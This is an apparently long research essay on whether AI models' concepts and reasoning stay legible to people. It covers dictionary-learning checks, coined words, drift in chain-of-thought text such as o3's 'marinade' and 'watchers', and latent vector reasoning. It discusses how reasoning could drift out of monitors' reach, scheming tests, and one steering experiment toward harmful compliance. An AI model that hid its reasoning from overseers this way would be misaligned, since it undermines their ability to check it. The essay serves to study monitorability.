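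Explaining most of the variance doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right features either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data with known features. They made 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added about 20 together to form each vector. Some features appeared far more often than others, as in real models. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features the autoencoders found were among the most common.

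If real models behave similarly, rare features are the most likely to be missing from the dictionaries learned from them. A concept that people have never needed to name could well be rare in human text, so dictionary learning may be worst at finding the features that no word names. However, the artificial features pointed in random directions, and features in a trained model may be better organised and easier to recover.

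### Dictionaries that disagree about the units

Counting the features that have names only makes sense if there is a definite list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that dictionary learning produces one.

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. Training rewards using fewer features at a time, so it favours the nine combinations, even though they add no information.

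Leask and colleagues found both new and combined features in real dictionaries. When they inserted features from a larger dictionary for GPT-2 into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary must have lacked that information. For instance, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but a dictionary of 768 had no similar feature.

To test whether large dictionaries contain features that combine simpler ones, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Using about four parts per feature, it explained 55% of the variance in the directions. When GPT-4o-mini saw only descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73%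 of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

A feature that seems to have no name may be a combination of several nameable ones. Splitting a familiar concept could also produce fragments that nobody recognises. The share of features without names depends partly on the size of the dictionary, so it can't by itself show how far a model's concepts are from human ones.

### Describable features from random networks

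Researchers can also test these measures on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of a similar size. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the original and random models.

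A language model described a sample of these features in the usual way. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used the description to classify whether the marks showed where the feature responds. These classifications scored similarly for features from trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

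A random network can still produce describable features because its input text has structure. Every "Tuesday" starts as the same vector, so a feature that responds to "Tuesday" can persist through several random layers, and such a feature is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. The usual score therefore doesn't capture the kind of abstraction that training adds.

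Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem when they kept the language model intact and made the autoencoder partly random. In one version, they fixed the direction of every feature at random. In another, they did the same with the weights that determine which contexts activate each feature. In a third, the directions started at random and could move only a limited distance. The table compares these autoencoders with fully trained ones, and higher scores are better.

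| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features track known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely editing features changes the output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results undermine a common argument that language models have human concepts, namely that most features in their dictionaries have sensible descriptions. They don't show that trained dictionaries are meaningless, because each partly random dictionary could still learn a good deal. Even the third version let a direction move by up to 37 degrees. Tests of a specific explanation are more convincing than sensible descriptions. For example, the helix led to detailed predictions about GPT-J's arithmetic, and a helix fitted to shuffled numbers failed.

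### Coining words for a model's concepts

In a 2025 position paper, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed inventing words for useful concepts that models have but people have no word for. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this work, Hewitt argues that existing human languages won't be enough to describe the increasingly complex concepts that models derive from their data.

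Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They added one token to the model's vocabulary. The token's vector started as a copy of the vector for an unrelated word, such as "accurate". They took 700 questions and added a request to each, such as "Give me a ~c answer", where ~c stands for the new token. They paired each question with answers that showed the intended concept, for example by being only one sentence long, and with the kind of answer the model would normally give. They then trained only the new token's vector, to make the first kind of answer more likely.

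Next, the researchers asked Gemma what the new word meant, although they had given it no definition. For a word trained on incorrect answers, Gemma wrote that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". They also asked Gemma a series of questions about each word and had a stronger model condense the replies into one longer description.

To check the descriptions, they replaced the new word in the request with its description and measured whether the model behaved the same way. The score is

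(result − usual behaviour) / (training examples − usual behaviour),

so 0% means no effect and 100% means that the description works as well as the training examples. Across seven simple concepts, the new words averaged 92%, the longer descriptions 83% and the first synonym that the model offered 25%.

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word trained on one-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" made little sense to the researchers, but it reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. The example shows that an ordinary English word in a model's vocabulary can affect the model in a way that the word's human meaning doesn't explain.

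Some of the other odd synonyms may come from the word that supplied the starting vector. The token for answers that often use the word "like" started with the vector for "single", and the model's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". The token itself worked very well, scoring 103%, but these synonyms scored only 1–2% and the longer description scored 32%. A model can therefore respond correctly to a concept and still describe it badly.

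Passing the test doesn't prove that a description is accurate either, because the score measures one effect of a concept and can miss differences in meaning. The longer description of the word for incorrect answers scored 127%, more than the new word itself. But that description was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Such replies would count as wrong, but they differ from ordinary incorrect answers.

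People also chose all seven concepts, so the experiment doesn't show that new words can capture alien concepts. The researchers came closer with a harder test, in which they trained a word for answers that a Gemini model gives a higher probability than a reference answer. People can state that rule in a sentence, but they would struggle to tell which answers satisfy it. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. Training this word together with words for short answers and answers containing more numbers may have helped, because some short answers were also more probable.

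This approach would be most useful for a feature that dictionary learning finds and nobody can describe. Researchers could collect text that activates the feature, train a new word on that text and ask the model to define the word. A good definition would show that the feature was merely unnamed. If the model couldn't define the word, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might still use the concept without being able to explain it.

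## When a model's written reasoning departs from ordinary language

Hewitt and colleagues deliberately gave a model a new word, but training can also unintentionally change how a model uses existing words. When this happens in a chain of thought, the tokens are still human ones, so these cases test whether a human vocabulary is enough to keep written reasoning close to human language. Apparently it isn't enough, although most of the known departures look more like shorthand or malfunction than alien concepts.

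### Codes that agents invented

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) coined the word "neuralese" for messages between AI agents that had learned to cooperate. In one game, two agents drove cars that couldn't see each other and had to cross an intersection without colliding. At each step, each agent sent the other a list of numbers, and training rewarded success in the game. Nobody could tell from the numbers whether the agents were reporting their exact positions or only announcing when they entered and left the intersection.

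Nobody speaks both English and neuralese, so the researchers compared messages by what they would lead a listener to believe. For each message, they estimated the probability that its sender was in each possible situation. The best translation was the English phrase that gave the most similar probabilities, as measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

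They could have matched messages by the listener's actions instead, but that can produce false translations. In their example, one language has a word for "hexagon" and another can only express "few sides" and "many sides". The listener has to pull a lever according to the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "few sides" is false but happens to make the listener pull the right lever.

These agents exchanged vectors and had no human vocabulary to begin with. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes two later studies that come closer to language models. Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) found that agents starting from scratch could invent a code in which abstract symbols combined in regular ways. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) trained language models to play games in which one model had to tell another which object it meant, and some words changed meaning.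 People now mostly use "neuralese" to mean reasoning in vectors within a single model. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) uses the word this way in discussing whether GPT-6 Astra will be harder to monitor.

### Why rewarding only the answer allows drift

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model reads a prompt x, writes a chain of thought z and then gives an answer y. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is therefore the probability of the correct answer, which is

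P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z | x).

The chain of thought affects the reward here only through its effect on the answer. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 90% of the time whether it writes "the cost is 12" or "the marinade is 12" in its reasoning. The average reward is 0.9 either way, so training neither encourages nor corrects a switch from "cost" to "marinade". If "marinade" led to the correct answer 91% of the time, training would favour it.

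Unlike answer-only rewards, supervised training on written solutions scores every token of the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the average KL divergence between what people would write in response to a prompt, including the answer, and what the model writes. They prove that drift has a finite upper limit under supervised training but no such limit under answer-only rewards. These results describe how much drift each kind of training permits, not how much it usually produces.

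They also prove that any cap on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and they suggest that making reasoning easier to monitor will therefore harm performance at the frontier. I don't think this follows, because their measure counts changes in the answers as well as in the reasoning. Suppose people get a question right 60% of the time. A model writes exactly the reasoning that people write but gets the answer right 99.9% of the time. Its drift is

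0.6 ln(0.6/0.999) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.001) ≈ 2.1.

At 99.9999% accuracy the drift is about 4.9, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, even though the reasoning is word for word the same. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can cause the drift. They reply that human-like reasoning would be wrong on a problem people usually get wrong, so a correct answer after it would mean that the words had changed their meaning. But the model could instead write correct reasoning that few people would have thought of, in plain English.

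### What holds the reasoning near human text

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that already writes like people. Sullivan and Koller cite Shenfeld and colleagues' argument that this training tends to find solutions close to the original model. If the model can already solve a task in ordinary English, there is little reason for its language to change.

Developers can also penalise a model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained two reasoning models, gives enough detail to show how weak this penalty can be. Let r be the probability that the earlier version gives to a piece of output, divided by the probability that the current one gives to it. The penalty is

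β × (r − ln r − 1), with β = 0.001.

If the current model is a thousand times more likely than the earlier version to write the output, r is 0.001 and the penalty is about 0.006. The rewards, by comparison, are rescaled within each group of 16 attempts at a problem, so if half the attempts are right and they differ in nothing else, a right one counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1. DeepSeek also replaced the earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. The penalty therefore discouraged sudden changes but did little to keep the model close to its starting point.

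A third method is to reward or demonstrate readable reasoning directly. DeepSeek turned to this after seeing what happened without it.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, without worked examples because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for following a required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, especially those two.

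Some changes didn't make the reasoning less readable. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training, apparently with their usual meanings. Sullivan and Koller point out that mixing languages isn't necessarily drift either, since bilingual people do it too.

For its second model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It then added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. If the target was English, a chain with 190 English words out of 200 would earn 0.95. To test the reward's effect, DeepSeek trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without it. The model's language became steadily less consistent without the reward, while consistency held steady with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores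 slightly.

This loss is small, but the reward makes the reasoning readable only in a limited sense. It depends on which language a word belongs to, not what the word means, so "the marinade is 12" would receive the full reward. The result also comes from one small model, so we can't infer from it how large the loss would be if we kept the meanings of words fixed in a much stronger one.

### A comparison on school mathematics

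Sullivan and Koller tested whether drift is greater when a task is new to the model. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using either rewards based only on the final answer or written solutions. They ran each combination of model and method five times with different random seeds.

To measure readability, the researchers cut each chain of thought off at ten points and showed the fragments, without the question, to three other models. These readers had to guess the first model's answer, whether or not it was correct. The researchers then repeated the test, using the other four runs of the same model and training method as readers. In the last two columns below, a negative number means that, over all ten cut-offs, the chains from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from supervised training.

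| Model | Correct before training | Correct after reinforcement learning | Readability to other models | Readability to sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Its reasoning stayed readable. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their reasoning became harder to follow, even for other runs that had started from the same model and trained on the same problems. Each run's reasoning seems to have changed in its own way. Comparing versions with similar accuracy gave much the same results.

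This fits the idea that new tasks cause drift, but only one of the three models represents a familiar task, and Qwen may differ from the other two in other ways. Readability is an imperfect measure of whether words have kept their meanings. Human-written solutions may simply lead up to the answer more predictably. In the researchers' example of drift, a Llama model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which could just be a mistake. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that studies define legibility inconsistently, and that a chain of reasoning can read smoothly while skipping a step that only a strong model could fill in.

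### "Marinade" and "watchers"

The best-known examples of odd language in written reasoning come from OpenAI's models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study that included reasoning from o3 and o4-mini. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the words "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" were heavily overused, often with several meanings, and hard to interpret.

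A commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours: Notes on Chain of Thought* reports that in this study "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. The commenter adds that the odd words were more common on difficult science questions than in tests for scheming, so they weren't limited to situations where a model might have something to hide. The comments also include a stranger excerpt from o3's reasoning, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

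Another commenter, who appears to have worked on the study, says that most of the repetition came from later safety training applied directly to the reasoning text. Before that stage, o3 looped much less, but some words had already taken on new meanings. If this is right, rewarding only the answers caused the shifts in meaning, and training on the reasoning itself made it less readable.

Similar language appeared when the evaluation organisation METR tested GPT-5. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a sample in which stray quotation marks appear in place of words, between fragments such as "Ear illusions". This may not be an independent case, since one commenter suspects OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models partly on o3's reasoning.

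### Cases from 2026

Apollo Research also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI reported the results in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), quoted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. About 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones. In those cases, the model was still using human words with their ordinary meanings. Apollo also found that foreign words were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

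Anthropic reported a milder change in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses* quotes a passage from it in which the company describes some increase in illegible thinking compared with other recent models. Little of this thinking was completely inscrutable, but some was so compressed that it was hard to follow, as Anthropic had also seen with Claude Mythos Preview.

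Even so, the reasoning of Claude and many other models is mostly readable. One participant in the discussion of o3 has read chains of thought from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and others, and finds o3's far stranger than any of them, including those of some models more capable than o3. This is decent evidence that strong reasoning doesn't require strange language.

The other models' readable reasoning is weaker evidence that reasoning stays readable if left alone, because developers may have trained those models to write readably. For example, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the signal used to judge its behaviour in about 8% of training episodes. Without knowing how each company treated its models' reasoning, we can't tell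 how much of the readability comes from human text and how much from later training.

### Code, shorthand or noise

The odd text could be a private code, in which words have meanings that only the model uses. It could be English shorthand, like hurried notes. Or it could be noise that training never removed. Deleting the text should hurt the answers if it is a code or shorthand, but not if it is noise. Replacing it with a plain paraphrase should do little harm if it is shorthand that the paraphraser understood. If it is a private code, a paraphrase based on the words' ordinary meanings should do about as much harm as deletion.

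Jose ran the deletion test in a 2025 study of illegible reasoning in frontier models. According to Sullivan and Koller, these models sometimes wrote text that looked like nonsense within otherwise valid reasoning, and they performed considerably worse when Jose removed that text. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the text was useful and therefore legible to the models.

The result suggests that the odd text isn't pure noise, but it doesn't show that the words have a meaning. Deleting them also shortens the chain, and a model might benefit from the extra computation at those positions whatever the words are. Replacing the odd text with random words of the same total length would help test this. Some participants in the o3 discussion also doubt Jose's results for DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose reasoning they find quite readable in practice. One proposed explanation was that the companies hosting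 the models had run them badly, but another participant says this turned out not to be enough.

There is better evidence that models can use shorthand that people can't read. Sullivan and Koller cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress text until only models could read it. A milder example is the clipped style of Claude models, which users call "Claudish". In this style, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge. A programmer can work this out, though it is irritating to read.

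Compression can't explain the loops, because repetition is a very inefficient way to store information. In one transcript from the o3 discussion, a model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on. Both sides of that discussion largely agree that such loops serve no purpose. They disagree more about words like "marinade" outside the loops. One participant says that models seem confused by these words in a prompt, which might suggest that the words have no stable meaning. Another replies that a model may process its own reasoning differently from a user's message.

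A paraphrase test would help explain the odd words from o3 and its successors, but it is unclear whether anyone has run one on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already used this method on their written descriptions of activations. I suspect the loops are mostly noise, much of the clipped prose is shorthand, and some words have acquired uses specific to the model.

Showing that a model uses a word in a private sense wouldn't show that the concept behind it is alien. If a model consistently wrote "marinade" where people would write "cost", readers would only need to learn that one substitution. An alien concept would require a word whose use no reasonable description could capture, and none of these cases has been shown to contain one.

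## Experiments with reasoning in vectors instead of words

Even o3's strangest chains of thought consist of human tokens. Latent reasoning removes the tokens from the intermediate steps, so it tests more directly whether feeding tokens back into the model keeps those steps close to human concepts. Much of the evidence comes from two methods, Coconut and CODI, which retrain an ordinary language model to pass a few vectors from step to step instead of writing out its reasoning.

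### How a model learns to stop writing

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the model's final vector back as the next input instead of choosing a token. A marker after the question switches the model into this mode. After a fixed number of vectors, a second marker switches it back to choosing tokens, and it writes the answer.

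The model learns to do this from problems with written solutions. One problem in GSM8k-Aug, a large set of school mathematics problems, is about Carmen, who takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus over a weekend, and the question is how long she spent on them. The written solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Training on a problem like this goes through stages:

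- At first, the model learns to write all three steps and the answer.
- Vectors then replace the first step, and the model has to write the other two steps and the answer.
- Vectors replace the second step too, which leaves only the final sum and the answer in writing.
- By the end, the model writes only the answer.

Hao and colleagues used two vectors for each step in mathematics, so their final model passes through six. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the loss that training minimises at stage k as

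L_k = E[−log P(s_k+1, …, s_M | h_k, x)],

where x is the question, h_k is the vector that stands in for the first k steps, and s_k+1 to s_M are the steps still in writing.

Hao and colleagues stress that this loss trains the vectors only to help predict the remaining text, not to compress the steps they replace, so the model could in principle find a better representation than the human one. But in Carmen's problem the remaining text includes "30 + 40 = 70", and a vector that makes the number 30 available helps the model write that. The loss therefore favours vectors that carry the intermediate results of the human solution, although the missing step itself doesn't count towards the loss.

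GPT-2 trained in this way solved 34.1% of the test problems, compared with 42.9% for a version that writes out its steps and 16.5% for one that answers directly. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained the model to use six vectors from the start, it scored 14.4%, so the vectors helped only when written steps guided the training.

CODI, a method by Shen and colleagues (2025), uses the written steps differently. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe explain in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), it trains a model that writes its steps alongside one that reasons in vectors, and pulls the two models' internal vectors together at a key token. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns by imitating another. The total loss is

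L = αL_latent + βL_written + δL_distil,

where the first two terms score the two ways of answering and the third measures how far apart the internal vectors are. CODI also passes each final vector through a small two-layer network before feeding it back. It does better than Coconut on arithmetic. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, GPT-2 scored 42.2% with CODI and 33.1% with Coconut, and the larger Llama-3.2-1B scored 56.0% and 35.7%. The versions of these two models that write their steps scored 41.6% and 59.4%.

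### Tasks that don't need the vectors

Before interpreting a vector, one should check that the model uses it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked this for both methods and both models, with six vectors per question. They used GSM8k-Aug and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, which ask whether something belongs to a category. For example, given "Tom is a bompus", "Every bompus is a wumpus" and "Every wumpus is a zhorpus", along with many irrelevant statements, the model should conclude that Tom is a zhorpus.

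They made each latent model stop early, after zero to five vectors, and checked whether its answer changed. On the logic puzzles, these models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors. The models that write their steps needed 47–98% of their steps to settle on an answer. On arithmetic, every latent model needed at least some of its vectors.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast when they removed every vector from GPT-2 models. They also tested two comparison models. One is trained in the same stages as Coconut, but its latent positions contain fixed placeholder tokens with learned embeddings, so nothing passes from one position to the next through the input. The other is a Coconut model that spends 30% of its training on examples from other stages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

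| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, vectors removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

The last model did better at arithmetic without its vectors. A likely reason is that the mixed training still included written steps, so the model went back to writing them when it had no vectors. A model that always writes its steps scored 41.9%.

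GPT-2 scores only about 77% on ProsQA when it learns from questions and answers alone, so if the vectors do nothing there, something else must explain Coconut's high score. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the difference to training. They built models that could each answer directly, write out their steps or use vectors, and trained them on the same data for all three. On the logic puzzles, using vectors instead of answering directly changed the score by at most 0.4 percentage points. Training on the written solutions had apparently taught the models to solve the puzzles in their ordinary layers.

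The result of the same comparison for arithmetic is less expected. Vectors improved the score by 5.9 points in one of the four models and by 0.9 in another, and lowered it slightly in the other two. A model that has always answered using vectors can come to depend on them, as Coconut's fall to 7.7% shows, even if they add little to what it could have learned to do without them. Arithmetic is therefore the better task for studying what the vectors contain, but even there the model may do little of its reasoning in them.

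### Reading the steps of a sum

Dilgren and Wiegreffe read each vector with the logit lens and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. The table covers Carmen's problem, which GPT-2 trained with Coconut answered correctly. It shows which relevant numbers were among the top three tokens at each step, with steps numbered from zero.

| Vector | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
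| Relevant numbers | 3, 10 | 30 | none | 5, 8 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

The results 30, 40 and 70 each rank first in their vector and appear in the same order as in the written solution. The vectors just before them contain numbers used to calculate them, such as 5 and 8 before 40. Anyone who knows the problem can follow the vectors almost as easily as the written steps.

A single example could be a coincidence, so the researchers automated the search over about 1,200 test problems. Their program starts from the answer and works backwards through a known solution. At each step, it checks whether the numbers used in the calculation appear in the top-ten list of an earlier vector. It ignores signs such as + and × because the vectors rarely encode them.

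For GPT-2 with Coconut, the program found the complete standard solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. This rose to 65% when any of several valid solutions counted, and to 93% when the program could also take numbers from the question. The other three models reached 65–71% when the program could take numbers from the question, but only 8–17% when it couldn't. These models seem to store the results of sums but not the numbers that go into them, perhaps because they can use attention to get those numbers from the question.

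As a check, the researchers searched the top-ten lists for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even with five such solutions to choose from, and with numbers from the question allowed, the program found one only 2–8% of the time. The lists are therefore not so long that any solution would fit.

The 65–93% range is still a generous estimate. With the allowance, Carmen's problem requires only that 30 and 40 appear before the final answer. A one-step problem passes automatically if the model gets it right. Most solutions from other problems also end in a different number from the model's answer, so they are probably easy to rule out. A harder comparison would use wrong solutions that still reach the right answer.

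A second test didn't need a known solution. The program took the highest-ranked whole number in each vector, looked for a calculation that could produce it, and then changed a number in the question. If vector 1 holds the result of 10 × 3, changing the 10 minutes to 12 should change the 30 to 36. The program tried three such changes per step, on 460 problems with suitable numbers. For GPT-2 with Coconut, it could assemble and verify a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when at least one of the three changes had to work, and for 67% when all three had to. It verified solutions much less often for wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points.

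This test is stricter because it shows that the numbers in the vectors depend on the question in the way the sums predict. Readability was uneven across models. Moving from GPT-2 to Llama lowered Coconut's share of verified solutions by as much as 49 points, while CODI's share hardly changed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also describe a study by Liang and Pan (2026), who gave CODI chains of calculations of various lengths. They found the intermediate values in short chains, but couldn't find the middle values in chains of three or more steps. Nobody knows whether the model skipped those values or stored them in a form that the lens couldn't detect.

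### Whether the readable numbers produce the answer

Both tests are largely correlational, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge. A model might compute 30 and 40, leave traces of them in its vectors, and calculate 70 in some other way.

Such traces arise easily, as Aswal and colleagues found with their comparison models. When they read the latent positions with the unembedding, tokens from the placeholder model, which never feeds a vector back, matched intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did. Some patterns that researchers had taken for signs of latent reasoning also appeared in a model that had only learned to write its steps and was then given latent positions. The vectors often contained the right numbers, but the match between each vector and the corresponding step became much worse for later steps.

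To find out which positions matter, Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one question and then on another with a different answer. They copied the vectors from the first run into the second at chosen positions and measured how far this restored the first run's output. On ProsQA, copying the latent positions restored nothing, while copying the question's positions worked well. On arithmetic, copying all the latent positions worked best for both Coconut and CODI. Copying single positions had only small effects.

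So on arithmetic, the vectors carry much of what determines the answer, but this doesn't show that the readable numbers are the part that matters. Aswal and colleagues found the directions to which the model's error was most sensitive. Removing those directions lowered arithmetic scores, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Aswal's team hasn't tested whether the directions correspond to words or numbers. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing directly whether the readable numbers matter, using CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Cywiński's team found the results of the first two steps of three-step problems in the third and fifth vectors, and showed by swapping activations that the model needed them. This is good evidence for readable reasoning, but only in one model on one kind of problem.

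### Placeholders or compressed steps

Two studies of larger models reach nearly opposite conclusions. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Coconut's vectors are uninterpretable placeholders, whereas *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they are faithful, compressed versions of the written steps.

Zhang and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason in five vectors instead of words, then gave each question the vectors from a different question. This changed 8–23% of the answers to a multiple-choice exam but barely affected accuracy. Swapping written chains of thought changed 53–75% of the answers. The researchers also pushed the models' activations in a direction that should make them comply with harmful requests. This succeeded in 12–58% of cases, depending on the model,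 when applied during written reasoning, but in at most 10% when applied to the vectors.

The choice of task explains much of this. Zhang and colleagues trained these models on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that smaller models don't need the vectors. The exam then tested knowledge of many subjects, which a model can often recall without intermediate steps. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, because a chain of thought usually has many more than five positions to push, and a chain taken from another question will often state the wrong conclusion outright.

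Chang and colleagues worked mainly with arithmetic, using models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map from the vectors to the activations of a model writing the same steps, and the mapped vectors closely matched those activations. When they read the vectors through the unembedding, the top token came from the written step 38% of the time. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) similarly found that linear classifiers could detect a human-labelled property in the vectors of a GPT-2 Coconut model.

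The match with the written steps may be less impressive than it looks, because both sets of activations come from the same question. A map could align them partly by what they contain about Carmen and her puzzles, without using any result such as 30. Chang and colleagues compared their map with using no map. A better comparison would be to predict the written steps from the vectors that the model computed while reading the question.

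The two studies' tests of cause and effect gave more similar results than their conclusions suggest. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Replacing them with another question's vectors changed 2.5%, whereas replacing written reasoning changed 95%. Small edits aimed at the right answer changed 21.5–24.1%, but the researchers chose those edits for their effect, so this result shows that the vectors can influence the answer, not that they normally do.

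This weak dependence can't come from logic puzzles. Models this large may be able to solve many school problems in their ordinary layers, with little need for the vectors. If so, the vectors could resemble the written steps yet contribute little to the answers, and both conclusions would be partly correct.

### Vectors that lie far from any token

Zhang and colleagues give another argument that the vectors are uninterpretable. They reduced the vectors of Llama 3 8B and the embeddings of its whole vocabulary to three dimensions and plotted them together. The vectors lay far from the tokens, which seems to support the worry that without token feedback, intermediate steps will drift into parts of the space that correspond to no word.

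But the distance was just as clear in a model that hadn't been trained to use vectors. Feeding back the final vector puts the model in this region from the first step, so the plot isn't evidence of drift. A final vector is also used differently from an embedding, since it has to give good scores when the model multiplies it by the unembedding. Many models have separate input and output tables, and a vector can be far from every entry in the input table while pointing clearly to the number 30 in the output table.

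Chang and colleagues point out that when a model uses the same table for input and output tokens, writing a token and reading it back amounts to moving the final vector to a nearby entry in the table. Feeding the vector back directly closely approximates this, as long as the vector was already near a token's entry. They report that latent reasoning works much better in models with a shared table than in models with separate ones.

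There is some evidence of real drift in other work. According to Aswal and colleagues, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of reasoning can become unstable when scaled up, with the vectors growing more alike and moving away from the region of the vocabulary. Such similar vectors can't carry much information about the problem, so this looks more like a breakdown than the discovery of new concepts.

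### Keeping the vectors inside the vocabulary

Some designs deliberately keep the vectors close to tokens, usually by feeding a weighted average of token embeddings back into the model. Suppose the model gives "30" a probability of 0.8 and "40" a probability of 0.2. An ordinary model would probably pick "30" and feed back only its embedding, while a model that blends embeddings would feed back 0.8 times the embedding for "30" plus 0.2 times the embedding for "40".

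Chang and colleagues use a mild version of this on models that have already been trained. They form a blend ẽ from all the token embeddings e_i and move the vector h part of the way towards it:

ẽ = Σ_i p_i e_i, where p = softmax(scores/τ)

h′ = (1 − α)h + αẽ

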